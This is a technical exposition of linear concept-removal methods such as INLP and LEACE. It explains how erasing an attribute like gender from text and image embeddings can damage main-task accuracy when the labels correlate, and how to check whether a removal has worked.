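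κ Φ((1 − ρ)/(0.5√(1 + ρ²))) + (1 − κ) Φ((1 + ρ)/(0.5√(1 + ρ²))).

| κ | ρ | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 94.2% | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 86.7% | 99.5% | 90.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 75.4% | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 62.3% | 99.8% | 66.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 51.1% | 99.8% | 51.6% |

Accuracy barely changes when the correlation is weak and falls towards chance when it is strong. All of the loss is in the majority groups. Accuracy rises in the minority groups, so someone who checked only those would conclude that the removal had worked.

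The exact figures depend on the noise. If its standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.5, accuracy at κ = 0.9 is 76.1% instead of 66.0%. Without noise, the head would make no errors at any κ below 1, because 1 − ρ would still be positive. The projection moves the majority groups closer to the head's boundary, and the noise then moves some of their examples across it.

A probe trained by least squares finds a different direction from the difference in means. It accounts for the overlap between the two features, and gives profession weight only for what it adds to the gender feature. In this model its direction is (0.25ρ, 1.25 − ρ²), which at κ = 0.9 is proportional to (0.33, 1). This tilts toward profession less than half as much as the difference in means, which is (0.8, 1). After one projection, the frozen head is still right 90.9% of the time.

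But the removal is then incomplete. The least-squares probe predicted gender with 98.5% accuracy before the projection, and the sign of the one remaining coordinate still predicts it with 81.0% accuracy. A new probe finds that coordinate, and since the embedding has only two dimensions, the second projection leaves nothing and the head's accuracy falls to chance. Projecting out the difference in means does more damage in the first round, because that direction is tilted more, but it makes the group means equal in one step, so there is no second round and the head's accuracy stays at 66.0%.

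The difference between the average representations of men and women also contains profession features, even though computing it requires no trained probe. This is because men and women in the data differ in profession as well as gender. Any linear method that makes gender completely unpredictable will lose some profession information.

### Where real embeddings differ

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not satisfy their assumptions. Each violation affects the argument differently, and most make clean removal harder.

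Real encoders may not keep the two kinds of features separate. Holstege and colleagues point out that a network trained on correlated data could have mixed them or dropped one, although they cite evidence that such networks tend to learn both. If the two overlap, projecting out the probe's direction can harm the main-task classifier even when the probe ignores profession completely. Suppose profession moves the embedding along (1, 0) and gender moves it along (0.6, 0.8), so an embedding is s_m (1, 0) + s_p (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (0, 1) responds only to gender, and a head with weights (0.8, −0.6) responds only to profession. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (s_m + 0.6 s_p, 0), which changes the head's score from 0.8 s_m to 0.8 s_m + 0.48 s_p. The head now depends on gender, although neither classifier used the wrong feature and the calculation does not involve κ. Projecting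 out (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which gender moves the embedding, would have left the head's scores unchanged.

Real data are also rarely separable. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a probe reached about 94.5% accuracy when the two labels were uncorrelated, so the concept features did not predict the concept perfectly. Training then favors a probe that also uses correlated features, because they improve its accuracy. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, the gender feature alone predicts gender with 97.7% accuracy, and adding profession raises this to 98.5%. The lemma shows that a probe can tilt without any gain in accuracy, but in practice tilting usually improves accuracy.

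A linear function can fit any labels on a set of linearly independent points, and points can be linearly independent only if there are no more of them than dimensions. With hundreds of main-task dimensions and few margin points, Assumption 3.3 can therefore hold by accident, even at κ = 0.5. The probe then puts some weight on main-task features, but that weight may reflect chance patterns in the sample and do little harm. This is another reason not to treat the lemma as a prediction of how much damage there will be.

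More dimensions also slow the damage when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it is in real embeddings. Each probe direction then covers only part of what a linear classifier could learn about the two labels, so INLP needs many more rounds. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, two directions would contain all of this information, however many dimensions the embedding had, and two least-squares projections would delete both. Real embeddings also contain a great deal that is unrelated to either label. When Kumar and colleagues tested real encoders, the embeddings became shorter but did not approach zero, even when the head's accuracy fell to chance. Their theorem had led them to expect shrinkage towards zero, and they attribute the difference to the probes never selecting features unrelated to the concept label. An embedding can therefore keep much of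 its length after INLP even when it no longer supports the main task.

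## How far accuracy falls as the correlation grows

The noise model in the previous section predicts that accuracy falls only a little when the correlation is weak and nearly to chance when it is strong, but its embedding has only two dimensions. Kumar and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. Both models were already several years old in 2022, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

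### A classifier that removal should not change

Removing a concept correctly can still lower accuracy. A classifier that used gender to predict professions, for example, should lose whatever accuracy gender gave it. Kumar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by starting from a clean classifier, meaning one that doesn't use the concept. Correct removal leaves that classifier's accuracy unchanged, so any loss is damage.

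The experiments used three real datasets and one made for the study. The clean classifiers were fine-tuned, both encoder and head, on examples that all had the same concept label. The MultiNLI classifier, for example, trained only on sentence pairs without negation words, so it could not learn that negation goes with contradiction.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Clean training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
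| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Tweets by non-Hispanic white authors |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain number words? | Sentence length | Sentences of one length |

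The concept labels in the real datasets are approximate. The negation label depends only on whether certain words, such as "nobody" and "never", occur in the sentence. The gender labels come from names and photographs on LinkedIn profiles, and an automatic method guessed race from the words and location of the tweets.

In Synthetic-Text, one can change the concept in the text itself. Each sentence has ten random words, either number words such as "fifteen" or other words such as "balloon", and long sentences also contain the filler word "pad" ten times. The encoder adds the 100-dimensional GloVe vectors of the words. Without added noise, the features for each label are enough to predict it perfectly.

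Kumar and colleagues then froze the encoder and the head and ran INLP for about 20 rounds. They set κ in the probes' training data by changing the sizes of the majority and minority groups. The real datasets had 10,000 examples each and the synthetic dataset had 1,000, and they held back a fifth for testing. Each result is an average over three runs.

### From a working classifier to random guessing

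On MultiNLI, the removal reduced the classifier to random guessing at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. The collapse took fewer rounds when κ was higher and did not happen at κ = 0.5. BERT and RoBERTa gave similar results.

The probes' accuracy explains this pattern. At κ = 0.5, the first probe was right 50% of the time, so it had found nothing in the embedding that predicted the concept. Its accuracy rose as κ increased, even though the classifier was still clean. The probe was therefore predicting the concept from main-task features, and projecting out its direction removed those features. INLP could reduce such a probe's accuracy to chance only by removing the features needed for the main task.

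Accuracy collapsed even though the projections deleted only a small part of the embedding. Twenty rounds remove about 20 of the 768 dimensions, or up to 40 if each projection deletes both weight vectors of a probe with two outputs. Deleting that many random directions usually does little harm. Fine-tuning on a single yes-or-no question probably concentrates the answer in a few directions, which the probes then find.

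On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, again faster when κ was higher. Kumar and colleagues make no exception for κ = 0.5, where the concept and the main task are uncorrelated, so correlation cannot be the only cause. One possible cause is that 20 rounds remove at least a fifth of the embedding's 100 dimensions. The probes may also have learned chance patterns, since they had only 800 training sentences.

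These results are for a frozen head. On all the datasets except Twitter-PAN16, Kumar and colleagues also retrained the head after every round. Accuracy then fell less, but still by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. Some main-task information therefore remained, and part of the collapse with the frozen head came from a mismatch between the old head and the new embeddings. On the real datasets, they retrained the head for only one pass over the data after each round, so longer training might have recovered more accuracy.

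The length of the embeddings did not indicate that accuracy was about to collapse, although *Shielded Representations* describes their eventual shrinkage to zero as a limitation of INLP.

### Stopping at the first drop

One precaution is to stop INLP as soon as main-task accuracy drops. Kumar and colleagues tested this rule on Synthetic-Text, where they could add or remove the filler words and measure the change in the classifier's predicted probability. A clean classifier should give nearly the same prediction for both versions of a sentence.

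At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after six or seven rounds. By then, changing the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal, so stopping at this point would leave a classifier that relied more on the concept than the original did. With a retrained head, the first drop came two rounds later, and the shift was about 10%.

The likely cause is the mixing described in the previous section, which can begin with the first projection. Accuracy can therefore drop too late to serve as a signal to stop. Further rounds also remove the main-task features, so continuing doesn't solve the problem.

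The 25% figure comes from an artificial dataset with an unusually simple concept. With real text, it is hard to rewrite a tweet so that only the author's race changes. The experiment shows that early stopping can increase reliance on a concept, but not how often this happens in practice.

### How closely the test resembles ordinary use

A clean classifier makes damage easy to see, but it is also close to the worst case for INLP. The concept did not vary in its training data, so fine-tuning did not train the encoder to represent it. If the embedding contains no concept features, a probe can use only main-task features, and it is best to remove nothing. A model trained on correlated data usually represents the concept too, because the concept helps predict the main-task label. The first probes can then use real concept features, so the first projections remove more of the concept.

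Still, the situation that Kumar and colleagues tested can easily arise in practice. Suppose someone removes gender as a precaution, without knowing whether the model uses it. At κ = 0.8, a probe that detects only profession can predict gender with up to 80% accuracy, which looks like clear evidence that the embedding contains gender. If they follow the usual rule and keep projecting until the probe's accuracy falls to chance, they will ruin a classifier that was already fair.

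The probes on the real datasets also had little training. One pass over 8,000 examples, with 32 per update, is 250 updates, and the learning rate for RoBERTa was 0.00001. A probe that stops so early tends to follow the average difference between the groups, which includes main-task features when the labels correlate. It may also have missed weak concept features, so 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5 doesn't prove that the encoder had none. But short training can't fully explain the collapse, because the classifier also collapsed on Synthetic-Text, where the probes had ten passes and a learning rate 500 times as high.

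Twenty rounds is within the usual range for INLP, but some of them may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found that most of INLP's effects on word embeddings came after a linear classifier could no longer predict gender. But in Kumar and colleagues' test, stopping once the probe's accuracy fell to chance would have helped only at κ = 0.5, where the first probe was already at chance. At higher values of κ, INLP would continue under this rule as long as main-task features remained.

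A more important difference is which examples the probes were trained on. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on both main-task classes together, so it could use the correlation between the labels. For their classification experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe within a single class, so it could not. Their sentiment classifier was still less accurate after INLP when the labels correlated, with 67% accuracy at κ = 0.8 compared with 75% at κ = 0.5.

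### Adversarial training

Training the encoder against an adversary has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training using the spuriousness score, which measures how far a classifier's minority-group accuracy differs from that of a clean one. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every κ but left it well above zero, and no setting of the adversary's strength removed the concept completely. On the other datasets, it brought no significant improvement. It also made clean classifiers on MultiNLI and Synthetic-Text start using the concept. This problem can't be detected from the adversary's accuracy, because the adversary can predict the concept with an accuracy of about κ from main-task features alone. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those of their lemma, an encoder that keeps some concept features can give the head a larger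 margin without making the adversary more accurate, so training favours keeping them. Holstege and colleagues later tested adversarial removal on photographs at κ = 0.9 and found a worst-group accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 72.4% without removal.

### Later experiments

Holstege and colleagues repeated the clean-classifier test using BERT and MultiNLI but a different concept, the presence of two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. They fine-tuned BERT on pairs without the exclamation marks, then ran INLP on data that included them. As in the earlier experiments, INLP removed more of the main-task features when the correlation was stronger.

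Their experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, is closer to ordinary use. The main task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept to remove is whether the background is water or land. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image model, on correlated data, so the original classifier did rely on the background. After removing the concept, they trained a new head and tested it on images without the correlation. The table shows average accuracy for the two majority groups, where bird and background match, and for the two minority groups.

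| κ in training | Majority, no removal | Minority, no removal | Majority, after INLP | Minority, after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| 0.6 | 91.9% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| 0.7 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.8 | 94.7% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| 0.9 | 95.2% | 75.2% | 75.7% | 91.3% |

Without removal, the classifier does better on the majority groups, as one would expect if it uses the background. After INLP it does better on the minority groups, and this reversed gap also grows with κ. At κ = 0.9, accuracy on the majority groups goes from 20 points ahead to more than 15 points behind. The classifier still uses the background, but now a water background makes it less likely to answer "waterbird". Holstege and colleagues found the same thing when they highlighted the parts of the images that influenced the predictions. In one picture, the water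 led the classifier to label a waterbird a landbird.

The noise model in the previous section shows the same pattern. The Waterbirds results show that this can happen in a real embedding and that retraining the head doesn't necessarily correct it.

Accuracy fell much less overall than in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. As κ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% after INLP and from 89.7% to 86.7% without removal. The difference is probably due partly to the retrained head and partly to an encoder that had real background features to remove.

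INLP raised worst-group accuracy from 85.2% to 88.5% at κ = 0.6 and from 83.6% to 85.2% at κ = 0.7, but slightly lowered it at κ = 0.8 and 0.9, where the original classifier relied most on the background. The gain at κ = 0.6 is uncertain because the results without INLP varied a lot between runs.

INLP does more damage to the main task when the embedding is small. Holstege and colleagues also generated embeddings of 20 numbers in which one feature determined the main-task label, another determined the concept label, and the two had a correlation of 0.8. INLP deleted mixtures of both features, which left the two main-task classes indistinguishable.

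Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, with INLP and a controlled range of κ, on newer language models. *The Confidence Manifold* applied INLP to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models but did not vary the correlation with another task. *MANCE* includes INLP in a comparison on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. It erases one attribute at a time and measures accuracy on the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least, using the correlations already in the data. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* treats the loss of task information as an established problem, citing Kumar and colleagues among others, and leaves INLP out of its experiments because newer methods had outperformed it.

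The closest recent evidence is for LEACE, one of those newer methods, which makes a concept linearly unpredictable in a single step. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to embeddings from four general-purpose vision models. They tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the main task and the other as the concept. They derived a formula that predicts the loss in main-task performance from statistics of the original embeddings, including how strongly the two labels correlate, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones across the pairs. In their analysis, the loss arises when a classifier has to distinguish the two majority groups, as it did with INLP on Waterbirds.

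He and colleagues also found that LEACE reduced performance on chest X-rays, where the main task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They used three encoders, two of them built for biomedical images. So the damage isn't limited to INLP or to the language models of 2022, but no one has measured how much INLP itself would damage a current language model.

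## Checking whether a removal has worked

The checks below need held-out examples labeled for both the main task and the concept. Each check can miss a failure that another would catch, so it is worth running several.

### Reading probe accuracy against κ

The usual first check is to train a new probe on the embeddings before and after the removal. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the probe's accuracy at predicting gender falls from 98% to 80%. The gender features may be completely gone rather than only partly removed, since a probe can reach 80% using perfect profession features alone.

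Noisy gender features could also produce 80%, so this result doesn't prove that the features are gone either. Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem with adversarial training.

The probe's accuracy in each group helps distinguish the two cases. At κ = 0.8, a probe that uses only perfect profession features correctly classifies every male surgeon and female nurse, but misclassifies every female surgeon and male nurse. A probe that uses only noisy gender features correctly classifies 80% of each group, provided the noise is the same in every group.

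A simpler method is to train and test the probe on data in which the labels don't correlate, as Elazar and Goldberg did, either by making the four groups equal in size or by using a single profession. Accuracy above 50% then comes from gender features or from other features that correlate with gender within a profession, such as a surgeon's specialty. Balancing removes only correlations between labeled attributes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations, even when trained on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept.

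κ is not defined for more than two professions. A suitable baseline is then the accuracy of predicting the concept from the main-task label alone. For the biographies, this means guessing the more common gender in each profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* includes a similar baseline in an experiment on toxic text. Predicting toxicity only from which of 20 topics a prompt belonged to gave 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The paper treats this as a limit on how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content.

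On correlated data, probe accuracy well below the baseline suggests that the removal has damaged the profession features the main task needs, because a well-trained probe would reach the baseline if those features were intact.

Chance level can also differ between versions of the same dataset. In the sentiment data that *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses, 63.1% of the tweets are in Standard American English. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a version of the same benchmark with balanced labels. A probe accuracy of 63% would therefore indicate a leak on the balanced version, even though it is chance level on the first.

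A linear removal can work and still leave accuracy slightly above chance, because linear guardedness limits a predictor's loss, not its accuracy. In the earlier noise model at κ = 0.9, no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant guess once the difference in means is projected out, but the sign of the remaining coordinate still predicts gender correctly 56% of the time.

### Testing the method on a clean classifier

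Kumar and colleagues' clean-classifier test can also check a removal method before anyone uses it on a real model. The way to train a clean classifier comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on sentence pairs that all had the same value of a linguistic property, such as past tense, so that the property could not help with the task. For the biographies, the test has four steps.

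1. Train an encoder and a head on biographies of one gender only, for example women.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy in all four groups on held-out data.
3. Freeze the encoder and the head. Run the removal on data with the real κ, using the settings planned for the real model.
4. Measure accuracy again in all four groups, with the head still frozen.

Any loss of accuracy in step 4 shows that the method damages main-task features at this κ, though some loss is unavoidable if the aim is to make gender unpredictable. The test can't show whether removal from the real model succeeded. A method that does nothing would pass, so any method also needs testing on a classifier that does use the concept. The test is close to the worst case for INLP, so the real model may lose less accuracy.

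Step 2 matters because training on one gender doesn't ensure that the head ignores gender. The gender features barely vary among women, so any weight on them acts almost like a constant, and training does little to push it to zero. The weight starts to matter when the classifier is applied to men's biographies. If it recognises male and female surgeons at clearly different rates, it may not be clean. An alternative is to train it on data with κ = 0.5, as Kumar and colleagues did for some of their adversarial experiments.

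A classifier's embeddings can contain a concept that the classifier doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe could predict tense with 82.8% accuracy from an encoder trained only on past-tense pairs, and with 82.9% accuracy from one trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When they trained the same type of encoder on the full dataset, starting from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. High probe accuracy before a removal is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses the concept.

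### Accuracy in each group

Average accuracy can hide both continued use of the concept and damage to the main task. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, the frozen head's average accuracy after the removal is 66% on test data with the same correlation. The same damaged head averages 81% on a test set with four equal groups, because the minority groups, where it does better, count for more.

An uncorrelated test set is still useful, because a classifier can't gain accuracy on it by exploiting the correlation between the labels. The results should include each group's accuracy as well as the average. Worst-group accuracy is the best single figure, since it drops whether the classifier favours the majority or the minority. It can also be low because one main-task class is harder, so it needs comparing with its value before removal and with the worst-group accuracy of a clean classifier.

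The minority groups are often too small for accuracy on them to be measured precisely. If both labels are balanced and κ is 0.9, a test set of 1,000 examples contains only 50 from each minority group. An accuracy of 90% on 50 examples has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a change of a few points after removal could be due to chance.

Group accuracy can improve only if the original classifier relied on the concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) prepared a test on Waterbirds images in which bird and background did not correlate. The three vision models it studied, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not appear to have learned the correlation. The measurements were too noisy to be informative, and the final evaluation omits them. Measuring the accuracy gap between the groups before removal would reveal this problem.

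When there are many professions, it helps to look at the true-positive-rate gap for each one, including its sign, because the root mean square used in many papers discards the sign. If a classifier goes from recognising men 20 points more often to recognising women 10 points more often, the root mean square falls by half, which looks like an improvement but doesn't show that the classifier now favours women.

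### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues proposed the spuriousness score to measure a classifier's reliance on a concept without identifying the concept's features. It compares the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups with that of a clean classifier:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc*(S_min)|.

S_min is the set of minority examples, Acc_f is the accuracy of the classifier f, and Acc* is the accuracy of the clean classifier. If f classifies 54% of the minority examples correctly and the clean classifier 90%, the score is 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.40. A score of 0 means the two classifiers are equally accurate on the minority examples.

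The clean reference is an estimate from training only on examples with one concept value. This leaves fewer training examples, which can lower the reference's accuracy and distort the score. In Ravichander and colleagues' data, only 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs had both main verbs in the past tense, so they compared their models with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The same precaution is sensible here.

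The score can't distinguish reliance on the concept from general damage. If the classifier with 54% minority accuracy has 95% accuracy on the majority, it probably uses the concept. If its majority accuracy is also 54%, the removal has probably destroyed main-task features. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.44 against the same reference.

The same formula works for probes, with the labels swapped. The reference is a probe trained within a single main-task class, so that it can't use the correlation. On Synthetic-Text, Kumar and colleagues found that the concept probe, which predicted sentence length, scored close to 1 in the early rounds of INLP at every κ, so it was relying heavily on main-task features.

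They also compared the classifier's score with ΔProb, the shift in the predicted probability when the concept changes in the input. The correlation between the two was 0.83 when they randomly flipped 10% of the labels in Synthetic-Text, and 0.95 when they flipped 30%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only six data points, and all of them come from adversarial training, not from INLP.

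### A failure that the score misses

The spuriousness score works poorly when a projection makes the classifier use the concept in reverse. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, projecting out the difference in means raises minority accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8% and lowers majority accuracy to 62.3%. The score is only

|1 − 0.998/0.977| ≈ 0.02.

The removal has ruined the classifier for most people, but the score is almost perfect. The score leaves out the majority groups, and an improvement in the minority groups can barely change it because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With a clean reference of 97.7%, a rise in minority accuracy can't produce a score above 0.023.

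Real embeddings can produce the same result. In Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the classifier trained at κ = 0.5 without removal, which has 90.3% accuracy on the minority groups, can serve as the clean reference. At κ = 0.9, the score falls from 0.17 before INLP to 0.01 afterwards. INLP had reversed the classifier's reliance on the background, but someone who looked only at the score would conclude that INLP had removed it.

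The same score for the majority groups is 0.36 in the noise model and 0.16 for Waterbirds after INLP. Both scores should be close to zero after a successful removal.

### Changing the concept in the input

The most direct check is to change the concept in the input, as with the filler words in Synthetic-Text, and see whether the prediction changes. In the noise model at κ = 0.9, switching a person's gender after the removal would change the predicted profession in 37% of cases, even though the spuriousness score is 0.02.

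Changing only the gender is harder in real text. Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography may leave "husband" in place, and the test can then underestimate how much the classifier relies on gender. A more thorough rewrite may also change clues about the profession, which could legitimately change the prediction. Even a small set of carefully rewritten biographies can be useful, though, because comparing each one with its original avoids the noise from comparing different people.

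A classifier that has collapsed also passes this test. If the removal has deleted everything the head uses, the prediction will be the same for every input, whatever the person's gender. The test therefore needs to be paired with a measure of main-task accuracy.

### Controls and non-linear probes

Main-task accuracy can also fall just because INLP removed many dimensions. One can check this by deleting the same number of random directions from the original embeddings, repeating this several times, and comparing the average drop in accuracy with the drop from INLP. If the drops are similar, the number of dimensions removed explains the damage. If the drop from INLP is much larger, the directions it removed contained information that the classifier was using.

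The random-direction control is weak because deleting 20 random directions out of 768 removes, on average, only 2.6% of an embedding's squared length, so directions learned from data will often do more harm. It also can't show whether the lost information was about gender or profession. A stricter control is to shuffle the gender labels among people of the same profession and run INLP on the shuffled labels. These labels have the same κ as the real ones but are otherwise unrelated to actual gender. Any harm beyond that of random directions comes from the correlation or from chance patterns in the sample. The shuffled run probably overstates the damage in the real run, where the probes can also use gender features.

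If the embeddings will serve several purposes, they also need testing on unrelated tasks. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed concepts from document embeddings, then checked for side effects on a range of benchmarks from MTEB, a standard collection for text embeddings. Good results on such benchmarks don't show that the main task is unharmed. In *Shielded Representations*, INLP lowered the correlation between GloVe embeddings and human similarity ratings only from 0.400 to 0.389, but such a general measure could easily miss the loss of a few features that matter for one task.

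A non-linear probe shows how much of the concept a linear removal has left behind. *Shielded Representations* reports that after INLP on the GloVe embeddings, a linear SVM predicted gender with 55.0% accuracy, but one with a radial basis function kernel reached 94.4%. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of non-linear SVM had done no better than chance. Differences in the probe's settings may explain the contradiction, so it is worth trying several probes.

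*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses a demanding version of this check, training a neural network with five hidden layers from three different starting points and reporting the highest accuracy. According to the paper, the weaker network common in earlier work, with one hidden layer of 100 units, would underestimate how much of the concept remains. Non-linear probes can use main-task features too, so they also need balanced data or a baseline that accounts for κ.

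A method designed for non-linear removal still needs to be checked with a linear probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger train a projection to match the distributions of the concept groups, but they note that it may not fully equalise the group averages, and a linear probe could use the remaining difference to recover the concept. They therefore also offer a version that begins with a linear removal.

If a non-linear classifier can still recover the concept after the projection, this matters little when only a linear head uses the embeddings, but it is a problem when other people will receive them.

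The table lists common results and their likely causes, using gender and profession as the example.

| Result after removal | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gender probe is near κ on correlated data and at 50% on balanced data | The gender features are gone and the profession features remain |
| Gender probe is well above 50% on balanced data | Gender features remain, or the probe uses another correlated feature |
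| Gender probe is at 50% on data with κ well above 0.5 | The removal deleted profession features, or the probe had too little training |
| A clean classifier loses accuracy, but deleting random directions does little harm | The probe's directions contain profession features |
| Deleting random directions does as much harm as INLP | The removal deleted too many dimensions |
| Accuracy is much lower in the minority groups | The classifier still uses gender |
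| Accuracy falls in the majority groups and rises in the minority groups | The classifier now uses gender in reverse |
| Accuracy is near 50% in every group | The head can no longer use any profession features |
| Accuracy is low with the old head but recovers after retraining | The old head no longer fits the embeddings, but they still contain the profession |
| A linear gender probe is at chance, but a non-linear one is not | Non-linear gender information remains |

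## What every complete linear removal has to give up

INLP deletes more than necessary. In the earlier example with two unequally noisy numbers, a single projection along the difference between the group means made those means equal, while INLP took two rounds and removed both dimensions. Later methods avoid this by calculating which directions must be removed. But when the concept labels correlate with the main-task labels, those directions include features of the main task, so even the best linear projection loses some main-task information.

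### The condition for a complete removal

A removal is complete in the linear sense if it achieves linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept has a lower loss than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this is equivalent to all concept groups having the same average embedding. If the concept is gender, the embeddings of men and women may still differ in any other way.

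One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, any linear predictor of gender has an average loss on men at least as high as its loss at the men's average embedding, and the same holds for women. If the two averages are equal, the predictor gives them the same score, so always guessing that score does at least as well as the predictor. The other half covers the case where the averages differ. Logistic regression can then beat the best constant guess by starting from it and moving its weights a small step in the direction of the difference between the averages.

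Equal averages also mean that no coordinate of the embedding has any covariance with the concept label. For a balanced label coded +1 and −1, Cov(z, y_p) is simply half the difference between the two average embeddings. A linear map P turns this covariance into P Cov(z, y_p), so the removal is complete exactly when

P Cov(z, y_p) = 0.

The covariance must lie in the kernel of P. For a concept with two values, the covariance is a single vector, so deleting one direction is enough. For a concept with k values, at most k − 1 directions must be deleted. The condition does not specify the range of P, the subspace in which the outputs lie, and the methods differ in which range they choose.

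### Four replacements for repeated probing

Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, uses an orthogonal projection, like INLP, to remove the difference between the group means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL; Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) computes the covariance matrix between the embeddings and the concept, then removes its leading directions from the embeddings. The two methods are identical when the concept has two values.

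RLACE, by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), still trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, but optimises it against a projection that deletes a fixed number of dimensions. The projection therefore has to work against the best classifier that remains, whereas each INLP round only disables the classifier it has just trained.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the projection that changes the embeddings least while meeting the covariance condition. It has three steps.

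1. Whiten the embeddings, which means rescaling and rotating them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate.
2. Delete the covariance with the concept by an orthogonal projection in this whitened space.
3. Undo the whitening.

For a concept with two values, the three steps reduce to one formula. Let c be the covariance Cov(z, y_p), μ the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix of the embedding's own coordinates, which must be invertible here. Then

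r(z) = z − [c^T Σ⁻¹(z − μ) / (c^T Σ⁻¹c)] c.

The term in square brackets is proportional to the score of a least-squares probe. This score determines how much LEACE subtracts from each embedding. LEACE subtracts along the difference in group means, whereas INLP subtracts along its probe's direction, so the group means can still differ after INLP.

The table shows the effect of this in the two-number example, where the group means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the second number is noisier. It gives each method's results for the whole population and for one man at (1, 3).

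| Method | Amount subtracted | Direction | The man at (1, 3) moves to | Difference in group means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (4z₁ + z₂)/17 | (4, 1) | (−0.65, 2.59) | (−0.35, 1.41) | 2.65 |
| Mean projection | (z₁ + z₂)/2 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 4.50 |
| LEACE | (4z₁ + z₂)/5 | (1, 1) | (−0.4, 1.6) | (0, 0) | 3.60 |

The man's second number is high but noisy, so it is weak evidence of his gender. LEACE gives it less weight than mean projection does and changes his numbers less. INLP makes the smallest change of the three only because it leaves some of the gender information in place.

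### What they save

LEACE's largest advantage over INLP is that it removes fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech, a concept with 18 values, from BERT's embeddings. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the embeddings by 360, and a probe still did better than guessing the most frequent tag. LEACE reduced the rank by 17, and the probe no longer did better than that guess.

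Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's embeddings of the biographies. Only LEACE brought a gender probe down to chance with a small change to the embeddings. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs no gradient-based optimisation. After LEACE, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true-positive-rate gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with BERT, INLP lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for a similar reduction in the gap. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the projected embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. Complete linear removal evidently left enough information in the embeddings for a new classifier to treat men and women differently.

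The choice between LEACE and SAL matters when the rest of the network stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured its prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Both methods meet the same condition for complete linear removal, so the extra loss with SAL comes from how it changes the rest of the embedding.

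### Why the covariance contains the main task

None of these methods escapes the correlation between the labels, because the correlation enters Cov(z, y_p) itself. He and colleagues split this covariance into two parts. For balanced labels, their formula gives, up to a constant factor,

Cov(z, y_p) ∝ 4κ(1 − κ) g + (2κ − 1) m.

Here g is the average difference between men and women of the same profession, and m is the difference between the average surgeon and the average nurse. We would like to delete the g term. The m term appears only because most surgeons in the data are men.

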